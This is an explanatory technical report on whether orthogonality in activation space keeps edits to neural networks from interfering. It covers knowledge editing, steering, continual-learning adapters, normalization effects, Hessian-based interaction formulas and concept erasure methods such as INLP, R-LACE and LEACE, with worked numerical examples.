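# Does orthogonality in activation space keep edits to a model from interfering?

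## Edits, directions and projections inside a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers often want to change a trained network, for example to correct a fact or teach it another task, without retraining it from scratch. An edit is any deliberate change to the stored numbers or to the intermediate results while the network runs. Many editing methods rely on a geometric argument that an edit orthogonal (at right angles) to whatever should stay the same will leave it unchanged. This report examines how far that argument holds, since it is used in concept erasure, knowledge editing, continual learning, some forms of fine-tuning and the steering of running models.

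Orthogonality in activation space keeps edits from interfering only under narrow conditions. An edit that leaves a layer's output unchanged on some set of inputs cannot affect how later layers process those inputs. Many methods only require the change in output to be orthogonal to a protected direction, and later layers can then mix the change with that direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied directions that govern whether a model refuses a request and concluded that "orthogonality alone does not imply independence under intervention".

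Developers want a guarantee against interference because they edit the same model many times, and new edits can damage earlier ones. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes this problem for long sequences of factual updates. Developers also want safety behavior to survive later training on unrelated material, but it often doesn't. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) point to models that lost their guardrails after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and call the appeal to orthogonality "false reassurance".

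### Layers, activations and weights

Most work on editing concerns transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. In the Qwen 2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues used, an activation has 1,536 numbers per token in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and most of them are in matrices that multiply the activations. Because the weights stay the same across inputs while activations are computed anew for each one, an edit to the weights applies to every input, but an edit to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it.

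Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such models, write a layer as two additions. With h for the activation that enters the layer,

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector after any layer is the initial vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. A change in an early layer therefore becomes part of the input to every later block.

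The MLP itself has the form

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity. In the original transformer σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Much of the difficulty with orthogonal edits starts here. Multiplication by a matrix is linear: the output for a sum of two vectors is the sum of the two outputs, so an added vector has the same effect whatever else is present. ReLU breaks this rule. It turns 2 into 2 and −3 into 0, but it turns their sum, −1, into 0 and not into 2. Attention is nonlinear as well, since it multiplies quantities computed from the activations with one another. So is layer normalization, a rescaling step that the formulas above omit and whose factor depends on the whole vector.

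### Inner products, projections and null spaces

The inner product of two vectors, xᵀy, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For (3, 1) and (1, 2) it is 3 + 2 = 5. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, as it is for (2, 1) and (−1, 2), where −2 + 2 = 0. Drawn on paper, these two meet at a right angle. But orthogonality depends on the coordinates. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of two turns the same vectors into (4, 1) and (−2, 2), whose inner product is −6. Wollschläger and colleagues, following earlier work on language models, caution that the coordinates in which a network holds its activations may not be the right ones for judging whether two concepts are separate.

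Orthogonality matters for editing because of the linear representation hypothesis, a working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space, that φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and that adding a positive multiple of φ to h strengthens it. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. If every concept's direction were orthogonal to all the others, one could adjust one concept without changing the measured strength of the rest. But there are probably too many concepts for that. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and according to the superposition hypothesis networks encode many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions can at best be nearly orthogonal.

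Near-orthogonality may still be enough to limit interference. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much adjusting one feature distorts a model's output, and the distortion is limited when the features are almost orthogonal. The proof assumes that activations are a sparse linear combination of features and that outputs follow a particular family of probability distributions, so it supports this possibility but doesn't establish it for real networks.

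A projection, as editing methods use it, removes part of a vector. Let the columns of a matrix V be orthonormal, which means that each has length one and is orthogonal to the others. Then Vᵀx gives the amount of x along each column, VVᵀx rebuilds that part of x, and the projection

P = I − VVᵀ

subtracts it (I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is). Take a single column v = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector x = (2, 1). Their inner product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of x along v is (1.2, 1.6), and what remains is Px = (0.8, −0.6). Projecting the remainder again changes nothing. Now compare readings before and after. Along r = (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to v, the reading is 1 both times. Along the horizontal axis, which is not orthogonal to v, it falls from 2 to 0.8.

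The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. For example, the one-row matrix (1, 1) adds the two coordinates of its input, so its null space is the set of all multiples of (1, −1). The inputs (3, 2) and (4, 1) differ by (1, −1), so the matrix sends both to 5.

Weight editing applies the same idea to the weight update. Suppose an editor adds an update Δ to a weight matrix W but wants the output on an input k to stay the same. After the edit, the output is (W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk, so it stays the same if Δk = 0. Replacing Δ with ΔP achieves this if P removes the direction of k. For example, let k = (3, 4), which is five times the v above, and let Δ = (1, 0), which would raise the output on k by 3. With the same P as before, ΔP = (0.64, −0.48), and (ΔP)k = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0.

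Protecting one input can weaken the update's effect on others. On the input (1, 0), the original update would have added 1 to the output, but the projected one adds only 0.64. If (1, 0) needed protection too, the two protected inputs would span the whole plane, and the only update that leaves both unaffected would be zero. Real layers have far more dimensions, but their room for such updates is still finite.

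### Three places to impose orthogonality

Methods that go by the same word differ in what they set at right angles to what.

Steering and related techniques often involve two directions in activation space. Wollschläger and colleagues started with a unit vector v that carries a model's tendency to refuse, and searched for another refusal direction r with rᵀv = 0. Removing v from an activation x then leaves the component along r unchanged: rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx. This holds exactly within a single layer, as in the example above with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses one direction for giving way to a user who offers no support and another for changing an answer when there is good reason to. The researchers tried making the two directions orthogonal so that steering could reduce the first behavior while preserving the second.

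In knowledge editing, the orthogonality constraint applies between a weight update and stored activations. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier editing methods in treating the matrix W₂ of an MLP as a lookup table. The activation entering the matrix is a key that encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and their location, and the output is the value, Paris. The keys of the facts to preserve form the columns of a matrix K₀, and the method requires the update Δ to satisfy ΔK₀ = 0. Every row of Δ is then orthogonal to every stored key, so the edited matrix returns the same values for those keys as before. In practice the protection is approximate, because real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused and the method has to treat nearly unused directions as free.

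Orthogonality between weight updates has been used in continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, train a small adapter for each task, an update of the form ΔW = AB in which A has only a few columns and B only a few rows. While the model learns task t, a penalty in the loss pushes AᵢᵀAₜ toward zero for every earlier task i. An earlier method, Orthogonal Gradient Descent, kept each new update orthogonal to the gradients of past tasks (the directions in weight space along which those tasks' losses change fastest), but it had to store all those gradients, which is impractical for large models. Wang and colleagues use the old adapters as a stand-in for the gradients.

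The constraint also has two versions that look alike but apply to different sides of the layer. In the original formula, the columns of A are directions in the layer's output, so old and new adapters write to orthogonal directions. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) restates the constraint as AᵢAₜᵀ = 0 with ΔW = BA, where the rows of A are directions in the layer's input, so the adapters read from orthogonal directions. Neither equation includes the earlier task's inputs, and neither by itself ensures that the new adapter has zero effect on them. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim only that strictly orthogonal adapters are free from "direct interference". They found that orthogonality did not separate what the adapters represent, although earlier work had suggested it would.

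### Two senses of interference

Suppose a city library's chatbot gives the wrong closing time for Sundays, so the staff edit the model to correct it. The chatbot's answers are also curt, so they apply a second edit to make them more polite.

An edit has a side effect when it is aimed at one behavior but also changes another. For instance, the politeness edit might make the chatbot agree with visitors who have the closing time wrong, whether or not anyone has corrected the fact.

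The other is an interaction, where the effect of one edit depends on whether a second is present. Suppose the chatbot gives the right time in 10% of conversations before any edit and in 90% after the correction alone. The politeness edit alone leaves the figure at 10%, so it has no side effect on this question. With both edits, the figure is 60%. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which here is 50 − (80 + 0) = −30 points. There would be a side effect but no interaction if the politeness edit lowered the figure by 5 points with or without the correction.

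Orthogonal edits can interact when a later layer multiplies the values they change. In an example adapted from *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), an activation is (3, 3) and the next layer multiplies its two entries, giving 9. Adding (1, 0) raises the result by 3, to 12, and adding the orthogonal edit (0, 2) raises it by 6, to 15. Making both edits gives 4 × 5 = 20, an increase of 11, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate increases. This extra term is always the product of the two changes, here 1 × 2. Attention contains products of this kind, and activation functions such as ReLU produce interactions between edits to neurons that are connected across layers.

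Researchers don't always distinguish interaction from side effects. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) consider someone who repairs a fact in a model and later compresses the model to run on a phone. They score the repair before and after compression, then repeat the test with the two steps in the opposite order. For the library's chatbot, scoring the correction before and after the politeness edit would show a fall from 90% to 60% for the interaction and from 90% to 85% for the side effect. The comparison detects both but can't show which one occurred.

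A stricter standard rules out both at once. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, take it from earlier work on adding the updates for several tasks to one model. It requires the output on each task's inputs to depend only on that task's update, and the output on all other inputs to match the original model's. This assumes that each task has its own inputs. The standard therefore fits an edit that corrects a closing time well, but it fits an edit that makes the model polite poorly, because a polite tone should show in every answer.

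Liu and colleagues prove, in a first-order approximation, that a model meets this standard if different tasks use separate internal features, and that the same separation makes the corresponding weight vectors orthogonal. On this account, orthogonality in a trained model results from separated features and is useful evidence of them, but it does not directly prevent interference. Liu and colleagues still impose orthogonality within each task's update because they see no tractable way to enforce the separation of features itself.

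## What orthogonality proves and where the proof stops

Editing methods use orthogonality to get two different guarantees. Zero-change protection keeps a layer's output unchanged on a set of protected inputs, and this guarantee holds through the rest of the network. Orthogonal-change protection allows the output to change, but only at right angles to a protected direction, and the guarantee holds only at the edited layer.

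### Zero-change protection

As shown earlier, an update ΔW to a weight matrix leaves the layer's output on an input k unchanged if ΔWk = 0. If this holds for every protected input, the later steps receive the same values as before. Those steps, including attention, ReLU and normalization, are fixed functions, so the network's final output on protected inputs also stays the same, however nonlinear the later steps are.

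Edits in several layers call for one more step, because a change in an early layer could alter what enters an edited layer further on. *PLATE* (2026), which introduces a type of adapter for continual learning, supplies the step by induction. Write the network as

hᵢ = σ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁), with h₀ = x

and require ΔWᵢhᵢ₋₁ = 0 for every protected x and every layer i, where hᵢ₋₁ is the activation in the original network. At the first layer both networks receive x itself, so (W₁ + ΔW₁)x = W₁x and h₁ is the same in both. Now assume that the two networks agree on hᵢ₋₁. The edited layer i then computes (Wᵢ + ΔWᵢ)hᵢ₋₁ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁, so they agree on hᵢ as well. Repeating this carries the agreement to the last layer.

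The induction shows that no edit meeting the condition changes the protected activations at any layer, so an editor can record them all once, in the unedited model. In a transformer, the condition has to hold at every token of a protected text, because attention could otherwise carry a change from one token to another.

Edits that leave the output for a protected input unchanged can still greatly change the outputs for other inputs, as a small network shows. Let W₁ be the identity matrix, let σ be ReLU, and let W₂ = (1, 1), so the last layer adds the two entries it receives. The protected input (2, 1) gives 3. Now edit both layers, with ΔW₁ having the rows (1, −2) and (0, 0), and ΔW₂ = (1, −2). On (2, 1) each update contributes 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is still 3. The input (1, 1) originally gave 2. After the edits, the first layer turns it into (0, 1), the last layer has the weights (2,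 −1), and the output is −1.

Zero-change edits can also accumulate. If two updates each vanish on k, their sum does too, so they cause no side effect on k and don't interact there. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) states that, during training, the loss on earlier tasks does not change if the update at every step lies in the null space of the stored inputs from those tasks.

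Requiring an edit to leave a layer's output unchanged is stricter than necessary. ReLU returns zero for both −3 and −1, so some changes to the output disappear at the next step. But relying on this would mean checking every later layer, which is unnecessary when the output doesn't change.

### Orthogonal-change protection

Let r be a direction along which someone measures an activation x, and let v be orthogonal to r. Adding any multiple of v leaves the measurement alone:

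rᵀ(x + αv) = rᵀx + α(rᵀv) = rᵀx

Directional ablation, the removal of v that Wollschläger and colleagues studied, is the special case α = −vᵀx (for v of length one).

The same algebra works for whole subspaces. *DSCA* (2026), a method for editing models that process images and text, gives each concept its own subspace, and its proof assumes that the subspaces are mutually orthogonal. An edit to one concept adds a vector in that concept's subspace. If the rows of Rᵢ are an orthonormal basis of subspace i, then RᵢRⱼᵀ = 0 whenever i and j differ, so projecting the edited activation onto subspace i removes every edit except the one to concept i.

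*Steer2Edit* (2026) uses orthogonal-change protection to turn a steering vector v (a direction that researchers add to activations to strengthen or weaken a behavior) into a permanent weight change. The update is ΔW = uaᵀ, so it adds (aᵀh)u to the output for an input h. The method requires that, for every h, this addition have no component along any z orthogonal to v. When h = a, aᵀh is positive, so zᵀu must be zero for every such z, which means u must be parallel to v.

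In this form, the update adds (aᵀh)u to the layer's output for an input h. Zero-change protection requires aᵀk = 0 for every protected input k and allows any u. Orthogonal-change protection fixes u and allows any a, so the layer's output changes on every input for which aᵀh isn't zero. Readings orthogonal to v stay the same, but the next layer receives a different activation, and orthogonality doesn't limit what that layer computes from it.

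### How later layers mix orthogonal directions

Even a linear layer can undo a right angle. Take the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1). The inputs are orthogonal, but the outputs have an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. (The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths. It is 0 at a right angle and 1 for parallel vectors.) In general,

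(Mu)ᵀ(Mv) = uᵀMᵀMv

so the angle after the layer depends on MᵀM, which here has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Right angles all survive only if MᵀM is a multiple of the identity, which means that the layer rotates or reflects its input and scales it evenly.

Adding (0, 1) before this layer doesn't change the first coordinate at that point. After the layer, the first coordinate is x₁ + x₂, so the same edit raises it by 1. Measuring the output along (1, −1) avoids this side effect, because it gives (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = x₁, but nothing makes the rest of the network use that direction. A linear layer can therefore give an edit a side effect, but it can't make two edits interact, because the effects of two added vectors add up.

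A single ReLU can make orthogonal edits interact. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and starts from (0, 0), where its output is 0. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so testing each edit separately would show no effect. Adding both gives ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. The interaction depends on the starting point. At (1, 1) the neuron is already active, so each edit adds 1, both together add 2, and the interaction is zero.

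Normalization also mixes directions, because it divides the whole vector by a measure of its length. Scaled to length one, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). Adding the orthogonal vector (0, 4) to the original activation gives (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). The edit leaves the first coordinate at 3, but the next block receives 0.6 instead of 1. Ablating the second coordinate of (3, 4) shortens the vector and raises the first normalized coordinate from 0.6 to 1.

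How much this matters depends on the size of the edit. If the added vector is orthogonal to the activation and a tenth as long, normalization shrinks every other reading by about 0.5%. If the two are equally long, it shrinks them by 29%. These figures are for RMSNorm, a common form of normalization that only rescales the vector and then applies learned weights. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the component along the vector of all ones. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that this component was already close to zero on average in the models it examined, including Llama 3 8B, so in those models the subtraction changes little, but the rescaling still applies.

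### A formula for the interaction

Let f(x) be a number that the network computes from an activation x, such as the score of a possible next word. The interaction between two edits u and v is then

I = f(x + u + v) − f(x + u) − f(x + v) + f(x)

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which studies the connections between components of a network, turns this expression into an integral by letting each edit grow from nothing to full strength. Define g(s, t) = f(x + su + tv) for s and t between 0 and 1. The four terms of I are then the values of g at the corners of a square. With u at full strength, adding v changes the output by

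g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂t (1, t) dt

and without u it changes the output by

g(0, 1) − g(0, 0) = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂t (0, t) dt

The interaction is the difference between these two integrals. Writing that difference as an integral over s gives a double integral of ∂²g/∂s∂t, and by the chain rule this derivative equals uᵀHv. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes how the slope of f changes from place to place. The result is

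I = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ uᵀH(x + su + tv)v ds dt

Orthogonal edits u and v do not interact only if the average of uᵀHv over the square is zero, and uᵀv = 0 does not ensure that. For example, the Hessian of f(x) = x₁x₂ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) everywhere. The orthogonal edits (1, 0) and (0, 2) give uᵀHv = 2, which is the extra 2 in the earlier example of a layer that multiplies its entries. Applying (1, 0) twice gives uᵀHv = 0, so those two edits do not interact even though they are parallel. Starting from (3, 3), they raise the product from 9 to 12 and then to 15.

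The two conditions coincide when H is a multiple of the identity, as it is for the squared length of x. They also coincide when u or v is an eigenvector of H, a direction that H only stretches, provided it remains an eigenvector across the whole square. Finding such directions takes work. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) estimates only the most and least curved directions for steering vectors, because the full Hessian is too large to compute at 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. H also depends on the input and on the behavior that f measures, while uᵀv does not, so the same two edits can interact on one prompt and not on another.

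The side effect of adding v alone, f(x + v) − f(x), is the average of ∇fᵀv along the straight line from x to x + v, where ∇f is the vector of first derivatives. If f depends on x only through rᵀx, then ∇f is parallel to r, so the side effect is zero when v is orthogonal to r. The normalization example doesn't meet this condition because its output also depends on the vector's length.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which analyzes experiments that swap activations between runs of a model, derives the same integral and adds an upper bound. The interaction is at most the length of u times the length of v times the greatest curvature in the region the edits span, so halving both edits cuts the bound to a quarter. The interaction is also zero if either change is zero, even when f has no derivatives. Zero-change protection makes u = 0 on a protected input, so the interaction there is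 zero whatever the later layers compute.

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, so a careless use of the integral would predict no interaction for the neuron above. All of the neuron's curvature sits on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which the joint edit crosses and neither single edit reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which uses Hessians to measure interactions between a network's inputs, requires continuous second derivatives and replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. It also lists sigmoid and GELU as functions that already meet the requirement. With a fairly sharp softplus (a sharpness parameter of 10), the neuron's interaction comes to 0.499, close to the true 0.5.

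### Orthogonal under which inner product?

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, and training a language model doesn't determine which one to use. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show this for the model's last step in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At that step, the model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next word y as a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transposed inverse of A, all the products λᵀγ(y) stay the same. For example, if λ = (2, 3) and two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their products with λ are 2 and 3. With A equal to the matrix M above, the word vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and λ becomes (2, 1). The products are still 2 and 3, so the model makes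 the same predictions even though the two word vectors are no longer orthogonal.

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian do not. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about a separable one. This leads to the formula

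⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The assumption doesn't determine the inner product completely. It leaves as many free parameters as there are dimensions, and the formula reflects the simplest choice.

In tests on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, most pairs were nearly orthogonal under this inner product, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts such as different verb forms. Park and colleagues also used the inner product to construct vectors to add to λ. After the words "Long live the", adding the vector for male to female made "queen" the most likely continuation, while the relative probability of "king" and "King" did not change. Orthogonality prevented interference here as intended, but the conditions were favorable because the edit acts on the last vector, which is followed only by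 the linear scores and their conversion to probabilities. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to later work.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, clarify which statements remain true after a change of coordinates. If activations change from x to Ax, a vector v added to them must change to Av, and a probe w, a vector used to read off a concept through wᵀx, must change to A⁻ᵀw. The product wᵀv is then the same in all coordinates. Orthogonal-change protection is therefore sound within its layer when r is a probe and v is an added vector. A right angle between two added vectors is a weaker fact, because only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling preserve it. Directional ablation also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it uses the same v to read the component and to subtract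 it.

The problem is worse inside attention. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys by taking their inner products. In ordinary attention, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its transposed inverse doesn't change the model's behavior, but it can give two keys almost any angle. Yao and colleagues conclude that no fixed inner product among keys describes the model itself. The problem is less severe in the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to rotate the whole stream in a model with RMSNorm and compensate in the neighboring weights without changing what the model computes, and rotations preserve right angles.

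That still leaves open whether Euclidean right angles in the residual stream correspond to separate concepts. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a reason they might. In a simplified mathematical model of next-word prediction, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) can push independent concepts toward nearly orthogonal directions, even though the training objective doesn't require it. But chance also produces near-orthogonality. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the orthogonality in Park and colleagues' results appears practically everywhere, including places where the theory gives no reason to expect it. The objection doesn't affect the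 definition of the causal inner product, but it makes a small cosine weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

Orthogonality isn't necessary for telling concepts apart either. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation as a sum of at most K units from a larger collection, and measures the overlap between units with an inner product derived from the activations. It proves that the units remain distinguishable if no two overlap by more than 1/(2K − 1), which is about 0.05 for K = 10. Individual neurons in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models did poorly on this standard, although as coordinate axes they are exactly orthogonal in the Euclidean sense. But the theorem is about decomposing activations, and doesn't rule out that editing one unit affects a behavior that depends on another.

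### Orthogonality and statistical independence

Two readings are statistically independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) ask which concepts matter to an image classifier, and consider one that scores an activation H by wᵀH. They prove that in three or more dimensions, the score can depend on a concept even when w is orthogonal to the concept's direction c, though orthogonality may seem to rule this out, and that independence does not imply orthogonality either.

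Their counterexample is an activation drawn uniformly from the surface of a unit sphere. The coordinate axes are orthogonal, and any two coordinates are uncorrelated because, whatever the value of one, the other is equally likely to be positive or negative. But the coordinates aren't independent, because their squares must add up to 1. If the first is 0.9, the second must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. The example is relevant to models that use RMSNorm, which puts every activation on a sphere before applying its learned weights, though real activations don't cover the sphere evenly.

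Conversely, readings along two non-orthogonal directions can be independent. Teneggi and Sulam construct an example with unit-length activations. A simpler example is possible without the restriction to unit length. Let A and B be the results of two coin tosses, and let the activation be (A, B − A). The reading along (1, 0) is A and the reading along (1, 1) is B. These are independent, although the two directions have an inner product of 1.

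If activations follow a normal distribution, orthogonality under a different inner product does guarantee that two readings are statistically independent. The covariance between the readings aᵀx and bᵀx is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. When this is zero, jointly normal readings are independent. *CausalAdv* (2021), a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, relies on this version of orthogonality to separate the content of an image from its style. But independence describes how readings vary across ordinary inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that edits, which impose values from outside, won't interact. Edits to the two inputs of the ReLU neuron above would still interact even if those inputs were independent coin tosses.

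### When zero-change protection fails

The proof of zero-change protection has no gap at the nonlinear layers, but its premise, ΔWk = 0, often holds only in part.

Exact null spaces are rare, so methods such as AlphaEdit use approximate ones. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) selects the directions in which earlier inputs have the least energy (sum of squares), and guarantees only that the change on those inputs is bounded, not that it is zero. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) protects the directions that hold 99% of the energy. Because energy is a square, the other 1% can amount to a tenth of an input's length. Such leakage also breaks the induction. If it shifts the hidden activation in the two-layer example from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the second update no longer cancels and adds 0.1 of its own. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity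 through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* points to a further problem in long sequences of tasks, where each round of interference makes the next estimate of the null space less accurate.

An unlisted input is protected only if it is a linear combination of listed ones. Protecting (2, 1) also protects (4, 2), and protecting two inputs protects all their sums and multiples. This extra protection applies to a single edited layer. A nonlinearity may turn the sum of two protected inputs into something other than the sum of their activations, and an update in a later layer can then affect the result. A reworded question, or the same question after a longer conversation, can produce activations outside the protected set even though its answer should stay the same.

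A protected input can also shift after the editor has recorded it. If another edit changes the activation that reaches the layer from k to k + δ, the update contributes ΔW(k + δ) = ΔWδ, which needn't be zero. In the two-layer example, adding the steering vector (0, 1) to every input moves the protected input from (2, 1) to (2, 2). Steering alone raises the output from 3 to 4, and the weight edits alone leave it at 3. With both, the first layer produces (0, 2) and the output is −2, an interaction of −6. Protecting (2, 2) as well would prevent this interaction, but only by ruling out every update to these two layers.

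## Removing a concept by projection

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer predict some attribute from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Developers use it to keep a system from relying on that attribute, and researchers use it to test whether a model was relying on it. The aim is to remove the attribute and keep all other information. Erasure alters the activation on almost every input, so zero-change protection isn't available, and any protection for that other information has to come from the choice of projection.

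### Three ways to choose the projection

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to compare the main methods by hand. The concept z and the coordinate x₁ are independent coin tosses, each −1 or 1, and the second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + z. The possible activations are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) when z = 1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) when z = −1. A good erasure method should keep x₁, since it carries no information about z.

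Iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the activations onto the null space of the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier can predict the concept (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*).

In the example, the first classifier's weights are (−1, 1), because x₂ − x₁ = z. Projecting out that direction turns (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), so the result still depends on z. The next round therefore removes (1, 1) too, which turns every activation into (0, 0). INLP has now deleted x₁, which is unrelated to the concept. This happens because the classifier's weights point along (−1, 1), whereas changing z moves the activation along (0, 1).

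*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a later method, R-LACE (2022), as a minimax game. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from projected activations, while an orthogonal projection learns to maximize the classifier's loss. The user decides beforehand how many directions the projection may remove. In the example, if it may remove one direction, the best projection deletes the second coordinate. That leaves (x₁, 0), from which no classifier can predict z.

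LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs neither rounds nor a game, because Belrose and colleagues derived a formula for the eraser:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here E[x] is the average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses it. The vector c is the cross-covariance between the activations and the concept. For a concept with two values, c points along the difference between the two groups' average activations. P is the orthogonal projection onto Wc, so it keeps the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the concept. The formula converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from x.

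In the example, the covariance matrix of the activations has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so W has the rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5. The cross-covariance is c = (0, 1), and whitening turns it into u = (−1, 2)/√5, which has length one. For the activation x = (1, 2), x − E[x] is x because the average activation is zero. Whitening turns x into (1, 3)/√5, whose inner product with u is (−1 + 6)/5 = 1, so its part along u is u. Reversing the whitening turns u back into (0, 1), and r(x) = (1, 2) − (0, 1) = (1, 1). The same steps take (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the other two activations to (−1, −1).

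R-LACE and LEACE both remove z here and keep x₁, but LEACE changes the activations less. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for deleting the second coordinate, because LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that x₁ predicts. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other eraser made of a linear map and a constant shift has a smaller mean squared change, whichever inner product is used to measure it. LEACE's projection is orthogonal under the inner product given by the inverse covariance of the activations, but generally not in the Euclidean sense.

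For a concept with two values, LEACE always subtracts a multiple of c. Readings orthogonal to c, such as the first coordinate in the example, therefore do not change. This is orthogonal-change protection, so it holds only at the edited layer.

### What linear guardedness guarantees

After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activation with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This property, called linear guardedness, holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

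Belrose and colleagues show that the property holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are enough because, under a convex loss, replacing each activation with the average of all activations with the same concept value can't raise a linear classifier's expected loss. If those averages are equal, the classifier now makes the same prediction for every input, so the original classifier was no better than a constant guess. LEACE makes the averages equal by removing all covariance between the activations and the concept.

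A reading can have the same average with and without the concept and still carry information about it. Suppose a reading x is −1 or 1 when the concept is absent and −3 or 3 when it is present, with all four values equally likely. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But the absolute value of x identifies the concept perfectly, and two ReLU neurons can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Any later layer with a nonlinearity might recover the concept this way. A threshold at x = 2 also gives the right answer 75% of the time, which doesn't contradict the proof because accuracy is not a convex loss.

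The proof is also only about what a new classifier could read from the layer, so it doesn't directly show how the edit affects behavior. Behavior depends on what the model's existing weights do with the edited activation. Those weights may never have used the concept, or they may respond to something else that the edit changed.

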